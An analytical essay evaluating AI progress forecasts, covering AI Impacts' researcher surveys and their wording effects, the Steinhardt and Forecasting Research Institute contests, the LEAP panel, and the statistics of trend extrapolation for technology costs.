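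AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its latest survey and got 2,052 replies, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Its researchers warn that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Judging by Field and colleagues' interviews, including more people from those companies would probably have made the forecast dates earlier.

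AI Impacts asks about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents give the number of years until HLMI has a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being possible. The others give the probability that it will be possible within a set number of years, such as 10, 20 and 40. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers to get a probability for every year, then averages the curves. The dates in the table are the years in which the average curve reaches 50 per cent, not a typical respondent's answer.

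### Every task, but not every job

In the latest round, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2042, but every job only 56 years later. This gap is the clearest sign in the surveys that the dates don't come from a worked-out view of the future.

The predicted dates for automating all tasks and all jobs should be close together, since every job is made up of tasks. Slow adoption can't explain the delay between them, because AI Impacts tells respondents to consider only what is feasible for both questions. Differences between the people who answered can't explain it either, because AI Impacts assigns the questions at random.

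Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two other differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Someone who expects a world war might therefore give a later date for full automation. But this could explain only part of the gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that, using AI Impacts' method, the 2023 respondents gave full automation a 20 per cent chance by 2051 and HLMI more than 50 per cent. To account for that difference, respondents would have to think a disruption about 60 per cent likely by 2051, even if it were certain to prevent automation.

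The other difference is that respondents asked about full automation first estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and think of a job that would be among the last to go. This probably makes them consider jobs that are hard to automate, such as priest or kindergarten teacher, which they wouldn't think of on reading "every task". If so, the later date may be the more considered one. But a person who had already thought carefully about HLMI would have had those jobs in mind without being prompted.

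In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2023) offers a less flattering explanation for the gap. He compares it to a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than supported the same right for "homosexuals". People without a settled opinion make one up when asked, so small changes in wording have a large effect. Many of the researchers had spent their careers on computer vision or robot arms, and may never have considered when machines would be able to do everything.

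In 2023, AI Impacts also used a third method, asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, and extrapolating from their answers. The median result was 19 years, compared with 24 when researchers were asked directly about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 93 when they were asked about full automation. Two of the three methods roughly agree, which slightly favours the earlier date, although human-level performance in one area is a lower bar than HLMI.

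### Asking for years or for probabilities

Researchers' forecasts change with the wording of the question, even when the event is the same. In 2023, the median respondent asked to name a time gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. The median respondent asked for a probability put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 30 per cent. If the researchers had a stable view, the second figure would also have been about 50 per cent. In the curves Grace and colleagues fitted, the 50 per cent date was 17 years away for those asked for times and 34 years away for those asked for probabilities.

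One possible reason is that asking when HLMI will be 90 per cent likely suggests that it will eventually be that likely. A respondent who doubts this has to give an enormous number of years, while someone asked for probabilities can give a low one.

The effect is strong for HLMI but not universal. Levermore (2023), from the think tank Rethink Priorities, looked for it in ten narrower forecasts from the 2016 survey, such as when AI could write a Top 40 song. Asking for probabilities produced later forecasts for five of them, the same forecast for three and earlier forecasts for two.

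### How to combine the answers

Some of the 2023 respondents gave enormous numbers. According to Adamczewski, the median answer for a 50 per cent chance of full automation was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years. AI Impacts averages probabilities instead, partly because that mean is unusable, but this method also has a large effect on the result.

Suppose five people give the chance of full automation by 2060 as 1, 2, 5, 80 and 95 per cent. The mean is 37 per cent and the median is 5 per cent. Both are correct, but nobody gave an answer close to 37 per cent, and the median would still be 5 per cent if the two highest answers dropped to 6 per cent. Real answers about full automation are often this divided. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of answers near zero and another near 100 per cent.

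A reanalysis of the 2023 survey data used medians and pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, which it treated as two versions of one question.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: HLMI only, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Adamczewski: both questions, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

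The 50 per cent date moved by 26 years without any respondent changing an answer. The year 2073 is a compromise between two dates that should have been close together, and it isn't necessarily a better forecast. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better way to combine answers, but he is much more confident that analysts should show how far respondents disagree. A quarter of them gave automation less than a 1 per cent chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60 per cent. He also replaced the gamma distribution with curves that fit each person's answers exactly, but this barely changed the totals.

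Readers mostly see only the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the researchers' date for full automation, which was 69 years later.

### Does the survey represent AI researchers?

Critics have mostly objected to the survey's estimates of the risk of human extinction, but their objections would apply equally to its predicted dates. They argue that few people replied, many skipped questions, and people who worry about AI were more likely to take part.

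Grace answers them in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). She argues that a 15 per cent response rate is normal for a survey of this size, and that a recent survey that recruited AI researchers in a similar way got 4 per cent. On average, 96 per cent of those who saw a question answered it. Some questions have few answers only because AI Impacts shows each person a random selection of questions. To avoid attracting people with strong views, AI Impacts described the topic in its 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and paid people to take part.

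AI Impacts also found that people who did their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and that those who did respond expected HLMI sooner than other respondents did. A representative survey would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

These are good answers to the charge that the sample is unrepresentative, but even if every AI researcher in the world replied, their answers would still depend on the wording. A larger sample cancels out individual errors, but not an error that the wording causes in everyone's answers. Grace accepts that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable". She argues that they are still worth collecting because governments have to act on some view of the future anyway, and the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is making policy.

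### Checking the nearer forecasts

Nobody can score the HLMI forecasts yet, but AI Impacts also asked researchers in 2016 about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay. Levermore judged that AI had achieved ten of them by February 2023, compared with the nine or so that the median forecasts implied.

Levermore gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent every time. The score would have been worse if the researchers had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or to come 1.5 times as fast. They also had some idea of which tasks would come first, because the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled the dates among the tasks, though he did this only once. Still, a forecaster who gave every task a 31 per cent chance would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known in 2016 that 31 per cent was the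 right figure, and Levermore's rounding made the researchers' score slightly worse, but the forecasts showed only limited foresight.

Alexander graded the same forecasts in June 2023 and was more impressed. By his count, researchers had predicted six tasks too early and six too late. They had expected AI to write a good high school history essay by 2023, and it did. They were badly wrong only about Angry Birds, a video game they had been 90 per cent sure AI would master by then.

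He then graded the 2022 round, in which AI Impacts had asked mostly different researchers about the same 32 tasks. This time AI accomplished nine tasks earlier than predicted and none later. This is the best evidence in the surveys for the common belief that AI researchers consistently underestimate the pace of progress.

The count of nine to zero is weaker evidence against the researchers than it looks, because the earliest date in the 2022 forecasts was 2024, so none of them could have proved too early by June 2023. A fairer test is how many tasks were achieved before the date by which the researchers had given them a 10 per cent chance. Eight of the nine were. If the researchers had been well calibrated, this should have happened with about three of the 32 tasks at most.

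The worst errors were about things AI could already do. In 2016 researchers expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, by 2026. Alexander judged that it could do so by 2021, but in the summer of 2022 the new respondents predicted 2025. The 2022 respondents also predicted that AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, though an AI system had beaten a World Series champion in 2019.

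Perhaps the researchers assumed that nobody would ask about something that had already happened, and so took the question to mean something harder. Alexander considers this and looks at tasks that no AI had done when the researchers answered, which couldn't have been trick questions. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and judges ruled that it could do five of these tasks. The researchers' predictions for the five had ranged from four to ten years.

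Researchers underestimated progress in writing and coding but overestimated it in games and robotics, so their forecasts were not consistently too slow. By mid-2023, AI still had not met the survey's standard for folding laundry or for beating the best players of the video game StarCraft, though the 2016 group had expected it to do both by then. Slow progress in robotics would delay HLMI, but not necessarily transformative AI.

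Both gradings also stop in 2023. The median forecast in 2016 was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks. Nine of those tasks had not been achieved when Alexander wrote, so their forecasts did not come due until 2026.

### Changing a forecast and never having had one

Forecasters should move their dates earlier if AI improves faster than expected, and someone who still gave the same date as in 2016 would be ignoring a lot of evidence. But forecasters may also change a date because they never had a firm estimate.

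Some of the movement in the surveys looks like learning. The HLMI date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, so researchers weren't just answering "45 years from now" each time. Then ChatGPT came out, and by October 2023 the date was 13 years earlier. Neither the mix of question wordings nor the wider invitation explains this change. Grace and colleagues found a significant shift among people who answered the same form of the question, and researchers from the newly added venues gave similar answers to those from the original two. The date for full automation also moved earlier in each of the last two rounds.

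Other results suggest that many respondents had no estimate to update. In 2016, 15 tasks got a forecast of exactly ten years, including assembling Lego, running a five-kilometre race on two legs, writing a hit song and working out the physics of a virtual world. A researcher who had studied each of these would be unlikely to expect such different tasks in the same year. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of full automation. Respondents probably used ten years to mean "difficult but not impossible" and 100 years to mean "not in my lifetime".

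Forecasts like these tend to stay the same number of years away as time passes. Alexander found that between 2016 and 2022 the typical predicted date for the 32 tasks slipped by three years, half as much as it would have if researchers had always named the same number of years. This may also explain why the 2016 group did so well. People who always say that a fairly hard task is about six years away will look prescient if it arrives six years later, but badly wrong if they are asked again just before it arrives.

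The change in the forecast date for full automation is even harder to explain as researchers learning from new evidence. Between 2016 and 2022, that date moved 28 years later, while the HLMI date moved slightly earlier. It is hard to think of a discovery in those years that would delay machines' ability to do every job by decades without also delaying their ability to do every task.

Wording also affected the forecasts more than events did. The HLMI date moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Within the 2023 round, asking for probabilities instead of years moved the date by 17 years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it by 69.

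Researchers can learn from events even if their estimates are unreliable, just as very inaccurate bathroom scales can still show that someone has gained weight. The change between two answers to the same question is therefore more informative than either answer. The surveys are good evidence that AI researchers think HLMI is much closer than they did in 2016, but they give us little reason to expect it around 2042.

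The surveys also can't show whether any particular person learned anything. Only about 45 of the roughly 740 people in the 2022 round had also answered in 2016, so comparing the two rounds mostly means comparing different people. Researchers have to question the same people repeatedly and score their answers to see who changes their mind and whether they do so for good reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to do this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

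## Who has predicted AI progress best so far?

Since 2021, several groups have collected precise forecasts of AI progress and later compared them with what happened. Most of the questions are about benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems, and most cover no more than the next three years. Someone who is right about next year's test scores may still be wrong about transformative AI. But these forecasting exercises are among the few in which AI specialists and superforecasters have answered the same questions about AI and had their answers scored.

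### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI progress on four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each benchmark by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt reviews two years of results in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023). The two most important benchmarks were MATH, a set of math contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level.

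| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had not expected AI to pass 50 per cent on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly optimistic. He suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse, but he couldn't check because they hadn't registered any predictions.

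Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, also underestimated progress. Steinhardt had paid them about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026, and they gave AI only about a one in four chance of doing better that year than it actually did in 2022. The other forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes came to about $80 per person for each benchmark, spread over four years, but Samotsvety's forecast suggests that lack of effort wasn't the only problem.

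The miss on MATH also depended on a coincidence. The record was about 7 per cent until Google published the results of a model called Minerva on the day of the deadline. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too high instead of too low.

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered forecasts for the following June. The results were 69.6 per cent on MATH and 86.4 per cent on MMLU. He had given a 41 per cent chance that the MATH score would be that low or lower, and a 66 per cent chance for MMLU, so neither result surprised him much. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did worst, because the MMLU result fell far outside their predicted range, even though they had a month longer to answer and could have read Steinhardt's reasoning. In July their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5 per cent, although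 he had pointed out publicly that combining two existing methods should already give about 74 per cent.

Steinhardt also assessed the domain experts and superforecasters from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Their forecasts were for 2024, not 2023, so he compared them with Metaculus forecasts for 2024 made a year later. A forecaster's 95th percentile is the score they give a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded, so if they are well calibrated, results should exceed it only one time in 20. Metaculus gave the MATH result a 25 per cent chance of exceeding the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and the MMLU result a 50 per cent chance. For the experts, the figures were 15 and 30 per cent. Both groups therefore looked overconfident, but the experts less so. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the experts, the superforecasters and Hypermind.

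He was both judge and contestant, and he admits that two questions are very few. But he had published his reasoning in advance, so he could also check whether it was right. Correct reasoning is better evidence of understanding than accurate forecasts alone, since a forecaster can get two numbers right by luck. He had expected improvements such as better prompting and further training on mathematics to add about 14 points to the MATH score. He later estimated the real gain at 18 points, and several of the causes were on his list. He had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data too.

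The researchers did better than in the previous year. Steinhardt had based his low opinion of them on informal conversations, whereas in the tournament they wrote down probabilities and could earn small rewards. He thinks the extra effort probably helped. Researchers who agree to register forecasts may also be better at forecasting than those who don't.

Some forecasters also had inside information. A participant in both Hypermind's contest and the tournament commented on Steinhardt's review that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. A participant who used that knowledge could have earned an excellent score without any forecasting skill.

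Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examines forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, of which 69 out of 111 had clear results by June 2023. It mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected too much progress. MATH and MMLU are probably more relevant to transformative AI than the average Metaculus question, but people also remember them because the forecasts were so wrong.

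### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 89 domain experts and 80 superforecasters took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other and whether accuracy on short-range questions was correlated with particular views about the long term. Participants revised their forecasts over four stages and had incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The subjects included AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

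By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute summarises the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). For four AI achievements, it gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
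| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. But both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

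These results suggest that experts may have led on AI because people who work on a technology tend to expect more from it. They would then forecast well when their field advances quickly and badly when it doesn't, without any special ability to tell which will happen. But the AI and climate experts were different people, so the tournament can't rule out that the AI experts understood their subject better.

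Across all the short-range questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants were no more accurate than a rule that always predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend.

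Forecasters who missed such large changes in AI could still lose to a rule that predicts no change, because many of the 38 questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Suppose four yes-or-no questions are about AI advances that happen, and 34 are about other changes that don't. The table gives each forecaster's Brier score in this example, where lower is better.

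| Forecaster | Chance given to each AI advance | Chance given to each other change | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialist | 25% | 20% | 0.095 |
| Generalist | 10% | 10% | 0.094 |
| "No change" rule | 0% | 0% | 0.105 |

The specialist is much better on AI, but she loses that whole advantage by giving slightly too high a probability to change on the other questions. If she had given the other changes 25 per cent as well, she would have scored 0.115 and lost to the rule, even though the rule missed every AI advance. The same thing can happen in the real tournament, which also asked for numerical estimates. An overall score depends heavily on which questions the organisers choose, so someone who cares about AI should give more weight to the AI questions.

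The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule, but it did not beat extending the trend.

More of the tournament's questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and domain experts 9 per cent. His opinion is a strange test for such an important question, but it will give a clear, public answer.

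### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI to the public, surveyed 421 people about their forecasts for AI progress in 2025. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, 73 per cent reported some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. The group already expected very fast progress. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, whereas AI Impacts' much larger 2023 survey of published researchers gave it a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

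| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
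| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, and the other three missed by 7 to 20 points. The five forecasts were much more accurate overall than Hypermind's on MATH and MMLU, though some of the starting values make them look more impressive than they were. For example, OpenAI's o3 raised the FrontierMath record from 2 to 24 per cent around the time the survey began, so respondents who knew about it had less progress left to predict.

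Respondents' least accurate benchmark forecasts were for Cybench. Some seem to have judged by how hard the tasks sounded, without looking at how fast scores were rising. Many also assumed companies would avoid publishing high scores, because proof that a model was good at hacking would attract scrutiny. To forecast the highest published score, respondents had to predict what companies would disclose as well as what their models could do.

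Respondents did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure, for the end of 2024, was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8 times, so their forecasts would have been too low even with the correct starting figure. They overestimated public concern about AI. Some expected job losses and safety fears to make it a leading political issue within the year.

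Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median estimate was 60 per cent for cybersecurity and 65 per cent for models acting on their own, and both ratings rose. The median was 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that rating rose too. Respondents had reasoned that models were unlikely to invent new weapons, but the rating could also rise if a model gave enough help to people with basic training.

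Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of transformative AI, came third out of the 421 forecasters. Reviewing her answers, she found that she had done reasonably well on OpenAI's ratings and had somewhat overestimated public concern. She counted her revenue forecast as a bad failure. She had expected revenue to roughly triple to about $17 billion, though she suspects the error came partly from the starting figure. Her revenue forecast was very close to the median, so despite her high rank she made about the same large error as the typical forecaster.

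People who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate overall, but the difference could easily be due to chance. We can't tell from these results whose HLMI date to believe, because two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI if only one of them thinks benchmarks measure progress towards it.

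### The LEAP panel

These contests mostly tested people once or twice. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public monthly over a planned three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its founding paper, describes surveys of what participants believe about AI's abilities, adoption and effects, and why. The experts include computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers.

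In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score AI would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

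The experts' forecast was clearly too low, but by how much is less certain. A reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the forecast of 14 per cent amounts to about two. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. If the 15 problems are a random sample of similar ones, a score of five is compatible with a true success rate of about 15 to 58 per cent. The panel also disagreed widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60 per cent by 2030.

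In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest time horizon that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, would have recorded for any model by the end of the year. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, here 80 per cent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

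That was already above the public's forecast and close to the other two groups' forecasts, with more than seven months left. Unless METR revises the measurement, the final figure can't be lower, so those two forecasts will be right only if the record rises by less than half an hour, after doubling in under three weeks. But the jump reflects when METR published its result as well as how fast AI improved, and anyone who answered in the last three days could already have seen the result.

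The same survey covered AGI, using an unusually demanding definition: a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, their median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

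These dates sound earlier than they are because they assume that it happens. If it has an 80 per cent chance of happening at all, and a 50 per cent chance of coming by 2050 if it does, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40 per cent. On the experts' figures, the overall chance would reach 50 per cent in the late 2050s. This calculation is approximate because it multiplies the medians of two separate questions.

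The panel also forecast AI's effect on society, which is closer to the question of transformative AI. It used the statistician Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies by that effect, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. On average, experts gave AI a 35 per cent chance of reaching level 9 or higher by 2040, and superforecasters gave it about 32 per cent.

The panel had answered this question nine months earlier, so the institute could see who had changed their minds. Among those who answered both times, experts raised their average forecast by 0.20 levels and superforecasters by 0.39. About three quarters of all participants stayed within one level of their first answer. Nobody knows yet whether these changes made the forecasts more accurate.

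### A mistake about what the panel had forecast

For LEAP, the institute described three scenarios for AI by 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23 per cent chance. This was one of LEAP's most striking early results, but the figure turned out to mean something else.

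But the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for AI progress, rather than asking for a probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted the question.

Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 23 per cent chance that progress will be so rapid that every panellist chooses the rapid scenario, and that otherwise none will. On average, she expects 23 per cent of the panel to choose it. Another forecaster is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23 per cent of panellists to misjudge it as rapid. Both will answer 23 per cent, so nobody can work out from the answer how likely a forecaster thinks rapid progress is without knowing how the forecaster expects the panel to disagree.

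The institute corrected its report to say that experts expect 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It also corrected *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. The critic thanked the blogger titotal for explaining the error and discussing it with the institute. The mistake doesn't affect the benchmark forecasts, but anyone who cited the 23 per cent as the experts' probability of rapid progress misreported their view.

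### Forecasts that haven't come due

The institute's further results since June 2026 are mostly new forecasts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert and superforecaster gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released both models, so the suspension didn't count, and forecasters who correctly expected governments to intervene soon get no credit for it.

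The latest wave, reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, ran in June and July. Most of its questions are about what will happen if AI progress is slow or rapid. For example, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5 per cent in 2050 if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, compared with about 2 per cent a year recently. Only one of these conditions can come true, so no one will be able to score the forecasts for the others.

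In February 2026 the institute reported that the panel expected AI systems to overtake the best human forecasters within the next few years. This may already be happening. In July the institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems had probably matched those forecasters on its own test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*, because the institute compared new AI systems with forecasts that humans made in 2024. The company has a commercial reason to object, but it is right that a proper contest would have both sides answer the same new questions. Even a clear win for AI would show only that it forecasts well in general, which doesn't mean it can predict its own progress.

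### Does knowing about AI help?

Tetlock's superforecasters succeeded in geopolitics without being specialists, but specialists did better on AI, where forecasting requires different habits. Most governments last the year and most disputes don't become wars, so a political forecaster can do well by starting from what usually happens and adjusting for facts that are mostly in the news. AI systems often break benchmark records, so assuming little change works less well, and the facts that matter may be in a technical paper that few outsiders have read.

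In the opening stage of the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 95 per cent chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be no higher than 55 per cent. Minerva had just reached 50 per cent. Steinhardt thinks the experts may have done better simply because they heard about Minerva in time. Specialists also knew of methods that nobody had combined yet, which is how Steinhardt could tell that Hypermind's MMLU forecast was too low.

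Forecasters who know the latest results can lose that advantage once other people learn them. In the panel's survey of late 2025, experts still tended to expect more progress than superforecasters where the two groups disagreed. By spring 2026, the superforecasters predicted an earlier date for AGI than the experts did. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks at an 80 per cent success rate by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. The superforecasters may have learned from their mistakes faster, or they may have overcorrected.

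The evidence doesn't clearly favour people with academic credentials either. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better than Steinhardt, and AI Digest's respondents, most of whom had little experience, came close on several benchmarks. Following AI closely and practising with probabilities may matter more than being a published researcher. But no contest has yet tested this by giving the same questions to senior researchers, interested amateurs and superforecasters who have all spent the same time preparing.

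### How much four questions can show

The experts' lead in the 2022 tournament looks decisive if each AI question counts as a separate test. Multiplying the probabilities that each group gave to the four outcomes shows how strongly the results favour one over the other:

Experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.0020

Superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.000031

Multiplying the probabilities for the four questions would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that is valid only if the outcomes are independent, and these weren't. MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the olympiad all test language models, and the same increases in scale and improvements in training helped with all of them. Once someone knew that language models had advanced faster than expected, success on any one of these tests was less surprising. If the four questions were one question asked four times, the results would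 favour the experts by only 2 to 1 or 4 to 1, depending on which question we kept.

Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how much is lost. If every pair of questions has the same correlation *r* between its scores, then *n* questions contain as much information about a forecaster's average skill as this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Four questions with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. Nobody has measured the real correlation, so 0.7 is only an illustration. But with a correlation that high, even a hundred questions would be equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones, so adding more benchmarks for language models would hardly help.

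Forecasters would need scores from many years and from questions that don't all depend on the same advances. This is hard to do with benchmarks because AI systems often come close to the maximum score within two years of a benchmark's release, according to Sarma and colleagues. Questions about revenue, regulation and public opinion don't become obsolete in this way, and they are closer to what transformative AI would change. A period of disappointing progress would also help, because language models have improved quickly throughout all these contests and people who always expect fast progress have never been penalized for it.

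## When does extending a past trend mislead?

Forecasters can extend a trend without knowing what drives it, yet even the median forecast in the 2022 tournament was no more accurate than this method. If AI trends are reliable, they could partly make up for the lack of experts.

### The record of 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested trend forecasts on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. Their model is called a random walk with drift. If *y* is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then

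*y* next year = *y* this year + μ + a random shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change. For solar panels it was −0.10, so the cost fell by about 10 per cent a year. The shocks accumulate, so after a bad year the cost continues from its new, higher level instead of returning to the old trend line.

To forecast the cost τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond added τ years of drift to the latest figure. New shocks will push the cost away from this forecast, and the drift itself may be wrong because it comes from only *m* past yearly changes. As a multiple of the variance of one year's shock, the expected squared error is

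(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The τ inside the brackets comes from new shocks, and τ²/*m* comes from misjudging the drift. A small mistake in the drift adds little error over one year but a lot over twenty. The table gives the square root of the formula, which is the typical error as a multiple of a typical one-year shock.

| Years ahead | Drift estimated from 5 changes | Drift estimated from 16 changes |
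|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

To test the model, Farmer and Lafond picked dates in the past, made forecasts using only the few years before each date, and compared them with what happened. They made 6,391 such forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew much as the formula predicts as the forecasts looked further ahead, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once they allowed for this, the same formula described the errors for very different technologies. The results include forecasts that failed because a trend changed abruptly.

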